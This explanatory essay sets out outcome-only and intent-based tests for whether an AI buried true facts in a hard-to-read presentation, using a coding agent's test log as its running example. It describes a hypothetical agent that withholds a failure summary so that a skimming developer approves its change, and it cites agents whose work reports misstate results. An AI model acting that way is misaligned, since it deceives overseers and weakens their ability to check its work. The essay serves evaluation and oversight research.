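# Judging whether an AI hid information in a hard-to-read presentation: outcome-only and intent-based tests

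## What the two tests ask

An AI system can state every relevant fact truthfully and still leave its reader uninformed, because the presentation makes the facts hard to find. People often call this obfuscation, but whether the word fits depends partly on why the system presented the facts that way. It may have meant to keep the reader from finding something, or it may have made the message hard to read without intending to. An evaluator using an outcome-only test ignores intent and checks only whether the same content could have been presented more clearly. Under an intent-based test, the evaluator finds against the system only if it chose the harder form in order to hinder the reader.

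This problem now arises in practice with coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run programs and then report what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that developers rarely follow each step, so the report is often their main account of the work. The researchers annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a false or unsupported one, in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to its summary line and announced "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Their detector compares each claim in a report with the agent's own records, so a report that simply reproduces the records will pass, however hard it is to read.

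Readers also do not read everything, so whether they see a fact in the middle of a long output depends partly on luck. *Atlas* (2026) recruited 14 researchers who use AI agents in their work. Seven said the output was too large to review completely, 13 said they skimmed and prioritized whatever looked important, and only two read a run's outputs from beginning to end. The sample is small and the habits are self-reported, but busy developers are probably not much more thorough.

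### How a true message conceals

The sender is the AI system that presents information, and the receiver is the person or system that must extract it. A presentation is the form in which the sender delivers a given content: its order, wording, length, layout and notation. Extraction effort is the time, work or computation that a specified receiver needs to recover a specified fact from a presentation. It depends on both the receiver and the fact. A script can search for the word "FAILED" with almost no effort in a log that takes a person several minutes to read. A log in which the failures are hard to spot may still show the total running time on its last line.

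A true message conceals a fact when finding the fact takes more time or effort than the receiver will spend. If it takes ten minutes and the receiver spends two on the message, the receiver misses the fact. The hindrance is either missing the fact or finding it only after a long delay.

Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015) explains that, under the "buried facts doctrine", a disclosure is insufficient if its presentation conceals or obscures the information. The fact may be buried in a voluminous document or split into scattered pieces that a reasonable investor would not put together. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020) describes a dispute in which the defendants argued that a stockholder could work out that an affiliate of the financial adviser stood to receive 40 percent of $14.025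 million, or about $5.6 million. The court rejected this argument, expecting the facts about such a conflict of interest "in plain English in one place".

Hiding information by making it hard to read is different from misleading people by selecting which facts to tell them, though a sender can do either using only true sentences. For example, someone who does not want a friend to board a plane can talk about real, recent plane crashes. Language models can also mislead by selection. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o still found largely effective ways to mislead people when the researchers allowed it to make only true claims. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), misdirection accounted for 95.8% of a game character's deception, and very little was outright fabrication.

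Models can be misled this way too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, selected and ordered truthful fragments to suggest rumours that none of the fragments established. Twelve of the fourteen models they tried accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and the model concluded he was the first victim.

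In these cases the receiver understands the message without much trouble but ends up believing something false, whereas the receiver of a badly arranged log fails to learn something true. Both can happen at once, since a developer who skims forty passing tests and stops there may well conclude that everything passed. A fact-checker who checks each sentence will find no errors in either case.

### Why difficulty proves nothing by itself

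An evaluator can't rely only on a score of how hard a message is to read, because some content is hard in any form. An accurate account of a bug that appears only when two processes run in a particular order will be hard to read, no matter who writes it or how good their intentions are.

Accounting researchers faced this problem years ago with company reports. Firms that make losses tend to publish less readable annual reports, and *Does corporate governance mechanism deter earnings management and enhance readability* recounts a dispute over the reason. Managers may use complex language to hide poor results, or bad news may simply be harder to communicate, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

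*Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) treats complex language in companies' quarterly earnings calls as a mixture of an information component and an obfuscation component, and estimates each. A larger information component was associated with less information asymmetry (the gap between what some market participants know and what others know), and a larger obfuscation component with more. A raw difficulty score combines both components, so a high score could mean that the speaker was either evasive or unusually informative.

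Comparing different presentations of the same content separates the difficulty of the presentation from the difficulty of the content. An available alternative is another presentation of the same content that the sender could have produced within a stated budget. The excess cost is the extraction cost of the actual presentation minus the lowest extraction cost among the available alternatives. If a message is hard because its content is hard, every alternative will also be hard, so the excess cost will be small.

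### Four hundred tests, three failures

Suppose a coding agent changes part of a program and runs the project's 400 software tests, each of which checks one behaviour. Three fail. The agent reports to the developer by pasting the complete, accurate log, which has one line per test in the order the tests ran. The failures are on lines 61, 212 and 348, in the same format as the passes around them.

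The agent could have sent the same log with one extra line at the top naming the three tests that failed. Writing that line takes almost no effort, and it adds no information because the names are already in the log. It makes the report easier to read but slightly longer, at 401 lines instead of 400, so an evaluator who penalised length would wrongly prefer the original.

Real test tools already print something close to the clear version. The Python testing tool pytest has a verbose mode that gives each test its own line, and by default it also prints a short summary of failures and errors at the end. According to its documentation, the summary makes failures easy to see in large test suites. If an agent uses pytest and sends the log without the summary, that looks suspicious, but it is only weak evidence of intent. The summary can be turned off with an option, and an agent that cuts long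 output to save space would lose the end of it without thinking about the developer.

Suppose two agents send this same log. Agent A pastes one line per test after every run, whether or not anything failed. Agent B has information that the developer skims the first screen and then approves, so it chooses the bare log over the summarised one to get the change approved. The developer is equally badly off in both cases.

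### The two tests

Under the outcome-only test, the sender obfuscated if the excess cost is above a set threshold.

Under the intent-based test, the sender obfuscated if the excess cost is above that threshold and the sender chose the harder form to hinder the receiver.

If the threshold is low enough for the log to exceed it, the outcome-only test flags agent A and agent B alike, and the intent-based test flags only agent B. There are four combinations in all:

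| Excess cost above threshold? | Harder form chosen to hinder? | Outcome-only test | Intent-based test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes (agent B) | Flags | Flags |
| Yes | No (agent A) | Flags | Does not flag |
| No | Yes | Does not flag | Does not flag |
| No | No | Does not flag | Does not flag |

The tests disagree only in the second row. This follows from the way they are built: the intent-based test is the outcome-only test plus a condition, and an extra condition can remove flags but never add any. If the outcome-only test flags 20 reports out of 100, the intent-based test flags somewhere between none and 20, and all of them come from the same 20. (Both tests have to use the same receiver, budget and threshold, or the guarantee lapses.)

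In the third row, the sender tried to hinder the receiver but failed, perhaps because the developer had a search box. It may seem odd that this does not count as hiding information under the intent-based test. Catching bad intentions even when they have no effect requires a different test from either of these.

Rules of both kinds are already in use. The buried facts doctrine, as stated above, is close to an outcome-only rule because it depends on the presentation and on what a reasonable investor would realise, with no mention of motive. The AI company Anthropic has an intent-based honesty rule for its Claude models, under which Claude "never tries to create false impressions", including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Because the rule covers what Claude tries to do, a model that produced a confusing log by accident would not have broken it, but Anthropic separately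 asks its models to volunteer information that the user would want.

### The dilemma about intent

Agent A is an awkward case for the outcome-only test, and agent B is an awkward case for anyone who has to prove what agent B was up to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe the same bind for manipulation. They sort definitions of manipulation along four axes:

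- Incentives: whether the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues are explicit that this is no claim about the system having a mind.
- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of the way in which the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
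- Harm: on one account that they review, whether the person would have been better off without the action.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent also counts accidents. Carroll and colleagues show this with the strictest definition that the other three axes allow, which is covert and harmful behaviour that the system had an incentive to perform. During training, a system may try actions more or less at random to learn their effects. It could behave this way by chance and never make a habit of it, and the definition would still count the episode as manipulation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a starker case, in which a judge who saw only outputs would label a system governed by coin flips deceitful a quarter of the time.

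A definition that includes intent needs a way to measure it. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent or on how much of it should be enough. The formal definitions they review mostly require access to the system's goals and its model of the world, and an outsider cannot read either directly from a language model.

The dilemma also applies to hard-to-read messages, but there its two sides are not equally bad. An evaluator who labels a random fluke as manipulation gets the diagnosis wrong, and probably the remedy too. But when the outcome-only test flags agent A, it identifies a real problem, since the developer had to go through 400 lines and one more line would have made that unnecessary. The evaluator makes a mistake only if they then say that agent A hid something.

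Much therefore hangs on the word. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's *obfuscate* entry gives the meaning as making something less clear and harder to understand, "usually deliberately". Merriam-Webster's *obfuscate* entry has "to make obscure" and "confuse", and does not mention purpose. So purpose is the normal implication, though it isn't quite part of the meaning. There is also precedent for dropping it. Courtis (2004), in *Corporate report obfuscation*, defined obfuscation by features of the text alone, namely low reading ease together with readability that varies a lot. (That definition involves no comparison with a clearer version, so it is open to the objection about content that is hard in any form.)

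If an evaluator runs the outcome-only test and reports that the agent obfuscated, most readers will take this to mean that the agent intended to hide something, which the test doesn't establish. The evaluator could follow Courtis and redefine the word, but readers may still assume the old meaning. It is probably safer to say that the test measures needless burden on the receiver rather than obfuscation. For agent A, the finding would then be that the developer had to search 400 lines for three names that the agent could have put at the top.

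## Running the outcome-only test

An evaluator runs the outcome-only test in seven steps:

1. Name the fact that the receiver needs.
2. Specify the receiver, including their tools.
3. Measure the extraction cost of the message that the sender actually sent.
4. Generate alternative presentations that the sender could have produced within a budget.
5. Discard any alternative that doesn't carry the same content.
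6. Measure the extraction cost of the remaining alternatives, and work out the excess cost.
7. Compare the result with a threshold.

In symbols, with c(m) for the extraction cost of message m:

excess(m) = c(m) − min c(m′)

The minimum runs over every alternative m′ that has the same content as m and can be produced within the budget k.

If the developer needs 24 minutes to find the three failures in the 400-line test log, at a little under four seconds a line, and 2 minutes with the version that names them in an opening line, the excess is 22 minutes. With a threshold of 5 minutes, the test flags the log.

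### The fact and the receiver

The evaluator should write down which fact to test for before looking at the message. Afterwards, it is too easy to pick whichever fact was hardest to find, and any long message will have one. The best guide to choosing the fact is the receiver's job. A developer who has to approve a change needs to know which tests failed, but probably doesn't need to know which ran slowest.

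The verdict can depend on the choice of receiver. If the same developer has a search tool, finding the failures takes 3 minutes in the bare log and still takes 2 in the version with the opening line. The excess is then only 1 minute, so the test no longer flags the log, even though the sender did nothing different.

Both calculations are correct, since a developer with a search tool does have less trouble. But an evaluator who can choose the receiver after seeing the results can get either verdict, so the evaluator also has to make this choice beforehand. A sensible default is the receiver the sender had reason to expect, with the tools such a person normally uses. Measuring the actual receiver is more realistic, but it makes the sender answerable for things it couldn't have known, such as the developer reading the log on a phone.

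The 3-minute figure also applies only if the developer thinks to search. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) describes three steps that take investors effort when they use company disclosures: learning that a disclosure exists, acquiring it, and integrating it into a judgment. An evaluator who tells test readers to find three failures does the first step for them. A better test gives them the developer's real task, deciding whether to approve the change. Some will then never search, because no one has told them there is anything to find.

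### Measuring the cost

The most direct method is to time people. Minutes are easy to interpret, but readers are expensive and vary a lot. Times can also be misleading when readers miss something. A reader who stops after five minutes, having found only two of the three failures, has a short time because they missed the third.

Measuring accuracy within a time limit avoids this problem. Every reader gets, say, five minutes, and the evaluator counts how many name all three tests. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the legibility of maths solutions by how accurately people with limited time judged whether they were correct. The method's weakness is that the results depend heavily on the time limit. With half an hour, nearly everyone will find the failures in either version of the log.

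Asking readers how hard the message was takes much less work than testing their comprehension, but the answers can mislead. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to original texts, versions simplified by a language model, or both, and then asked multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 44.3% with the originals to 48.2% with the simplified texts. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and modest in many other subjects, yet readers reported more confidence and less difficulty in most subjects. In pilot studies, the researchers found that long texts turned the comprehension task into a search task, so they shortened the texts. An evaluator of test logs should keep the full length, because the developer has to search the logs too.

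The test readers should also see some clean logs, so that the evaluator can measure false alarms. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to review patches (changes to a program) written by coding agents. When given organised but unchecked evidence about possible omissions, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches in a small development set, but it also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. An evaluator who measured only the catches would have overrated this presentation.

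A weaker language model can stand in for the human reader, which makes it practical to measure thousands of messages. Some evidence supports this substitution. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check, and people with limited time also became better at checking them. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), weak models tried to finish problems using part of a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers ranked twelve stronger models by how much their reasoning helped, and the rankings based on two different weak models had a correlation of 0.90.

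However, stand-ins can agree with each other and still misjudge how hard a text is for people to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model compress passages into a mixture of symbols, abbreviations and several languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered questions about the passages accurately, but university students did worse than with the original text. The comparison used only ten passages, but it shows the risk that a report in this style would seem easy to read when tested on a stand-in and be very hard for the developer.

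Choosing a smaller model doesn't guarantee a weaker reader either. In the review task, Guo and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model caught 70% of defects from the organised evidence, while a 235-billion-parameter model caught 28%. The evaluator should compare any stand-in model with timed human readers on a sample of the same kind of message, and repeat the comparison if developers start using the score to train systems.

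### Which alternatives count

The budget k limits how much work the sender could have put into a clearer version. Without a limit, the test would flag nearly everything, because a team of editors with a month to work could improve almost any message. One workable rule is to set k at a small share of the work the sender had already done, say 1%. An agent that spent an hour on a change would then have 36 seconds to make its report readable, which is ample for one opening line. A larger budget makes sense when many people will read the message, since a clearer version saves time for each of them.

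If the test also required that the sender knew of the clearer version, an agent that never looked for clearer versions could never fail. The evaluator would also have to establish what the agent knew, which is nearly as hard as establishing what it intended, and the main attraction of the outcome-only test is that it avoids that problem. Without the requirement, the test does seem harsh on an agent that never thought of the clearer version, but the budget gives most of the same protection if it includes the effort of finding the alternative. A layout that the agent would have reached on its first or second attempt counts as available, but one that took the evaluator 500 attempts doesn't, even if writing it out takes seconds.

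Hindsight is harder to deal with. The evaluator knows that the developer needed the three failures, but the agent may have had to guess. A rewrite aimed at one known fact will beat almost anything written without knowing which fact mattered. So whoever writes the alternatives should receive only the log, instructions and knowledge of the reader that the agent had.

Another copy of the sender is an obvious candidate to write the alternative reports. The evaluator can tell it to make the report easy for a developer to use, without mentioning failures in the instructions, and whatever it produces is clearly within the sender's ability. But a system with bad habits will repeat them in the alternatives, so the measured excess will be too small. A human editor or a stronger model may set a standard that the sender couldn't meet, which would make the excess too large. The choice of writer hardly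 matters for the test log, because almost any competent writer would put the failures first.

The alternatives shouldn't all be shorter than the original. Roytburg and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-32B's reasoning averaged 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gemma-3-12B's averaged only 686. The longer reasoning helped the weak readers more, ranking second among the twelve models, while Gemma-3-12B's ranked seventh.

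Using the shortest measured time among many alternatives also introduces a statistical error. Suppose the original and twenty alternatives all really take readers 10 minutes, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The shortest of the alternatives' twenty measured times will be about 6.3 minutes on average, so the evaluator will typically find an excess of nearly 4 minutes where there is none. To avoid this, the evaluator can pick the fastest alternative with one group of readers and then time it again with a new group.

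### Checking that the content is the same

A rewrite may be quicker to read only because it leaves something out. Suppose an agent reports on a planned change to a database, and the developer needs to know whether the change is safe to run. Working through the report takes 9 minutes. A rewrite that reads "The change is safe to run" takes 1 minute, so the excess appears to be 8 minutes, above the threshold of 5. But according to the original, the change is safe only if a queue contains no entries in an old format. A rewrite that keeps this caveat and explains how to check the queue takes 6 minutes, so the real excess is 3 minutes and the agent passes.

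Comprehension questions may not reveal that a version leaves out an important caveat. If the question is whether the change is safe and the evaluator marks "yes" as correct, readers of the version without the caveat will score very well.

This is likely to happen often, because evaluators will mostly use language models to write the alternatives. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. The models changed the expressed certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example from a radiology report, a model turned a possible explanation for a finding into a definite one.

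Telling the model to be careful may not help much. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries with their source texts. They found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies made overly broad conclusions more likely, though the models they used date from early 2025 or before.

Guidroz and colleagues describe a check that an evaluator could adapt. A model splits the original into single claims and looks for each one in the rewrite, then looks for claims in the rewrite that have no counterpart in the original. They used this check to tune a simplifier, scoring each rewrite by subtracting a weighted error total from a readability score of up to 10. A completely missing claim lowered the score by 0.2 points, so a rewrite that dropped one claim but gained one point of readability scored higher overall.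 In the outcome-only test, an evaluator should instead disqualify a rewrite if it omits a claim that bears on the fact.

The test should check separately whether a rewrite keeps each claim's level of certainty. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, scores this apart from whether the rewrite keeps the claim at all. Belem and colleagues had a model compare each original with its rewrite, in both orders and without labels, and judge which sounded more certain. Its judgments correlated at 0.47 with the consensus of human annotators, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator. Neither correlation is high, so someone should read the borderline cases.

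A text shouldn't lose marks in the content check for being hard to read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the legibility and coverage of a model's written reasoning separately. Reasoning in a language the user can't read gets the lowest legibility score, but it can still get full marks for coverage if it includes every necessary step.

All these checks assume that the evaluator knows what "same content" means. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams and sentences that were "informationally equivalent" but took different amounts of effort to use. Under Simon's 1978 definition, two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer all the information in either one from the other. The bare log and the log with an opening line clearly meet this definition.

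But this definition puts no limit on how long the inference can be. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that had to make Django, a web framework, reject values other than true and false in a certain kind of database query. The agent's patch checked whether the value was equal to true or false, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. Anyone who knows Python well could infer this from the patch, so a report announcing the bug is informationally equivalent to the patch alone. If the evaluator counted that report as an available alternative, the test would flag the agent for burying a bug that it had presumably never noticed.

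Such an alternative would also seem to help a lot for very little effort. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues removed a piece of logic from each of 15 patches. Naming the missing piece raised an 8-billion-parameter model's detection rate from 7% to 100%. Most of that gain comes from finding the problem, and very little from presenting it well.

Requiring only that both versions state the same facts causes a different problem. A rewrite that lists the 400 results alphabetically keeps every result but loses the order in which the tests ran. If one test failed because the previous test left a file behind, the developer can no longer work that out.

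A reasonable standard probably combines the two ideas. The alternative should state only what a reader could take directly from the original, and a reader with unlimited time should be able to draw the same conclusions from both with the same confidence. The safest alternatives keep the original intact and add a guide to it, as the opening line does.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold of zero would flag almost every message, because a rewrite can nearly always save the reader a few seconds. The threshold should at least be larger than the measurement error. How much larger depends on what the evaluator is worried about.

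If the worry is wasted time, a fixed number of minutes works well, since minutes add up across readers and messages. A ratio is less useful because 24 minutes against 2 minutes gives the same ratio as 12 seconds against 1 second.

If the worry is that readers miss things, a fixed limit on excess time can give the wrong answer. For example, a developer might spend 4 minutes on each report. A report that takes 5.5 minutes, when a 1-minute version was available, passes with an excess of 4.5 minutes, but the developer misses the fact. A better test for this purpose is whether the message took longer than the reader was willing to spend when an available alternative would not have.

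### Several receivers

One log may have several readers. The developer wants the failures, a script needs a fixed format, and another engineer is looking for slow tests. If we work out the excess for each reader separately and then take an average, we may fault the sender for not producing a log that is ideal for all of them, even when no such log is possible.

Suppose a report costs a developer and an auditor 8 minutes each. One alternative would cost the developer 2 minutes and the auditor 20, and the only other alternative would do the reverse. Taken separately, each reader has an excess of 6 minutes, above the threshold of 5. But both alternatives average 11 minutes, so the sender had already chosen the best single message. The evaluator should average the costs of each message across its readers, and only then look for the cheapest message. (If the sender could easily have sent each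 reader a different version, the separate figures are the right ones after all.)

The evaluator also has to decide how to weight readers in the average. Counting every reader equally is simple, but it can hide a serious problem. If nine readers lose no time and the one who must approve the change loses 40 minutes, the average loss is 4 minutes and the message passes. A separate limit on the time lost by anyone who can stop the change would prevent this.

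The weighting is harder when some readers are machines, because what suits machines may not suit people. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) reports that company filings that demanded more effort from people also tended to be more accessible to machines. This may reflect how much large firms have to disclose, and isn't necessarily a sign of bad reporting.

### Usable information

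Minutes work as a measure for a person reading a log, but they are awkward for comparing a person with a program. Computer scientists have a more general measure. Classical information theory defines the information in a message as how much it reduces the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader loses no information when the facts are scattered or even encrypted.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information in terms of the reader's computational limits. In the paper's example, intercepted encrypted messages contain a lot of information, in the classical sense, about an opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the encryption can use almost none of it.

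Let X be the message and Y what the receiver wants to know. A set V of prediction rules represents what the receiver is able to do. Each rule takes the message, or no message, and returns probabilities for the possible values of Y. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value, so confident mistakes cost the most. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that the rules in V can reach with the message, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without it. The usable information, in bits, is the difference:

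I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

(V must always allow the receiver to ignore the message, which ensures that the result is never negative.)

For example, suppose half of all test runs pass completely and half contain one failure, which is equally likely to be on any of the log's 400 lines. Y is whether the run contains a failure. Someone who reads the whole log gets 1 bit of information, because Y is a yes-or-no question with even odds. A developer who reads only the first 40 lines sees the failure in one failing run out of ten and otherwise learns almost nothing, so the log has about 0.05 bits of usable information for that developer. It would have 1 bit if it opened with a line stating whether the run contains a failure. The excess is the usable information in this best alternative minus that in the actual log, or about 0.95 bits.

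Processing a message can increase its usable information about Y, as decryption does, even though in classical information theory processing never adds information. The measure fits the outcome-only test well because a clearer presentation is processing that the sender could have done for the receiver. Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information can be estimated from samples, with a known margin of error, as long as the set of rules isn't too complex.

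*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to representations inside learning systems, where one part may encode a fact in a form the next part can't use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related theory in which what counts as structure or randomness in data depends on the observer's computing limits.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) comes closest to using the outcome-only test. Using over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, Frey and Ethayarajh estimated how much usable information each listing's text gave about whether an AI model would select the product. Listings from after ChatGPT's release had 0.143 bits more than earlier ones, out of a possible increase of 0.355. For human readers, the estimate fell by 0.015 bits, and the margin of error for that change included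 zero. Frey and Ethayarajh needed no evidence about the sellers' motives, and they call their definition "outcome-based, not intent-based".

The newer listings may differ from the older ones in content as well as presentation, so the 0.143 bits are not an excess as the formula defines it. Frey and Ethayarajh came closer to comparing listings with the same content when they had a model reword old listings without changing the facts. The rewording raised the usable information by only 0.018 bits.

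Usable information is hard to measure for human readers because nobody can write down the set of rules they can use. Frey and Ethayarajh instead had people estimate how well someone else could predict their choices from the listing, which is rather indirect. Usable information is also an average over many messages. A version for single messages exists, but its value depends on the population the message comes from. An evaluator judging one log would therefore have to choose which other logs to compare it with. A log with three failures will score differently in a project where most runs fail than in one where almost every run passes.

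## When a clearer version existed but nobody meant to hinder

The outcome-only test flags any report whose excess reading effort is above the threshold, whatever the cause. Often the cause is innocent verbosity, which is needless length or difficulty that the sender did not choose in order to hinder the receiver. For example, Agent A pastes the full test log after every run. The usual innocent causes leave different traces, which an evaluator can look for once a report has failed the test.

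### Rewards that favour length

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. If it scores longer answers higher when the content is the same, training will make answers longer regardless of who reads them.

In 2024, Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding earlier chat models for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from reward-based training, according to DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). Wang, Tian and colleagues offer an explanation in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A reward model has to combine everything people care about into one score, and traits that are easy to detect, such as length, remain in that score. Padding an answer is also easier than improving its reasoning. None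 of this requires an aim to hinder anyone, though whether training favoured length itself or its effect on readers is a separate question.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences by rewriting answers to exaggerate one trait at a time. The reward models they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with lists 89.5% of the time. Human judges mostly agreed with the models about lists but disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, which can make a report hard to use without making it longer.

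The preference for jargon may have grown from a slight preference in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Across the study's five traits, the exaggerated trait had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

Newer reward models don't all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct answer that was either short (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer.

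| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than chance with short answers and seems to have rewarded length itself. The other four penalised padding, sometimes so heavily that they scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length. The result may not hold for other subjects. On a broader set of questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose with length (a correlation of 0.267), although some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher scores.

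Before attributing a long report to a reward model that scores long answers higher, an evaluator therefore needs to test the reward model the developer actually used. They can pad the flagged report with empty sentences and score both versions. If the padded version scores higher, the explanation is plausible, and the system should also write long reports when it has only good news. If it scores lower, the length came from somewhere else. A system trained on a reward model that scores short answers much higher may leave out the sentence the developer needs to know where to look.

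A model can also learn verbosity from its training examples, without any reward. DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, trained pairs of image-understanding models that differed only in their data. In the largest pair, the model trained on curated data used less than half as much computation per correct answer, partly because more of its answers were right and partly because they were shorter. Verbosity learned this way should be visible before reward training starts, so a developer who kept a version of the model from before that stage can check for it.

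### Writing more when unsure

Models also tend to write more when they are unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, called this "verbosity compensation" and compared it to the way people hesitate. They gave 14 models questions with very short correct answers and told them to be as concise as possible. When asked for the size of a dataset, which was 3,029, a model replied "It is very large". When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, apparently to increase the chance of including the right answer.

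On average, the verbose answers contained 12 percentage points less of the correct answer than the concise ones. Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty in four of the models, and in all four it was higher when the answers were longer.

They suggest a mechanism that doesn't involve the reader. A model picks each token according to its probability. When the model is confident, the token that begins the right answer is much more probable than the others. When it is unsure, the probabilities are flatter, and the model may begin with something safe, such as words from the question. It then has to finish the sentence it started.

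These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models do this. Any answer of more than three tokens counted as verbose, even "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds", which would hardly slow a reader down.

If uncertainty makes a system long-winded, the system should be as long-winded about doubtful good news as about doubtful bad news. An evaluator can estimate how unsure the system was by asking it the same question several times and seeing how much the answers vary. Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the 400-line test log, because the log lists the three tests that failed.

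### Other readers, templates and caution

A report may be hard for one reader because the agent wrote it for another. For example, a log in a fixed format suits a script that reads it every night but is hard to read for a developer who opens it once. The evaluator can rerun the outcome-only test with the reader the report seems to suit. If the excess difficulty disappears, the agent was probably writing for that reader. This is a weaker excuse if the agent had been told that a developer would read the report.

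Copied templates are easier to recognise, because the form stays the same whatever the news. *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) notes that companies' regulatory filings often contain boilerplate that changes little over time, whereas the language of earnings calls varies from one period to the next. For a coding agent, the evaluator can compare the flagged report with the same agent's reports on runs where everything passed. Agent A's logs will have the same layout in both. But if an agent normally adds a summary line and the line disappears when tests fail, a template can't be the explanation. (A template that clears the agent may still raise questions about whoever designed it.)

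An AI can make a fact hard to find by adding too many qualifications out of caution. A company may tell its model to add warnings to anything that touches on law or medicine, and after a few paragraphs of them the reader may miss the one that matters. Caution is probably the cause if the hedges depend on the topic, appear with both good and bad news, and mostly disappear when the evaluator removes the instruction. A qualification isn't excessive if it changes what the reader should do.

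Reward models are probably not the source of this caution if they resemble the five that Fein and colleagues tested. Those models were on average 22.6 percentage points less accurate at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Training with such a model would discourage hedging, so if a system still hedges heavily, its instructions are the first thing to check.

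### Splitting complexity in two

These checks work on one report or one system at a time. Bushee, Gow and Taylor tried to do the same statistically for thousands of speakers at once, by separating the complex language in earnings calls into an information component and an obfuscation component. They used 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011. On such a call, managers give a prepared presentation and then answer questions from analysts, who study companies for investors.

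They measured complexity with the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables)

The analysts provide the benchmark. They talk about the same business on the same call, but they want to get information out, so they have little reason to obfuscate. If their questions are complex, the business probably is too. Huang and Bushee (2019), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, set out the equation from the original study:

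Fog(manager) = β₀ + β₁ × Fog(analysts) + business variables + e

The business variables include the company's size, debt, acquisitions, research spending and restructuring charges. The regression finds the weights that best predict the managers' scores across all the calls. The predicted score is the information component, and the residual e, the part the equation doesn't predict, is the obfuscation component. If the equation predicts a score of 13 for a manager and the actual score is 15, the method attributes 2 points to obfuscation.

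Bushee and colleagues then compared both components with information asymmetry, which they estimated from how far a company's share price moves for a given amount of trading. Before they split the complexity of managers' language into the two components, more complex presentations went with more asymmetry, but more complex answers went with less. After the split, the two components were related to asymmetry in opposite directions in both the presentations and the answers.

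The opposite signs are good evidence that the split captures a real difference. If the information component had contained a lot of obfuscation, or the obfuscation component a lot of information, the two would have looked more alike. Bushee and colleagues also found the same result when they controlled for tone, jargon and word count, and when they compared the same manager at different times. This last check matters because a manager's stable habit of speaking in long sentences can't explain why asymmetry changes from one call to the next.

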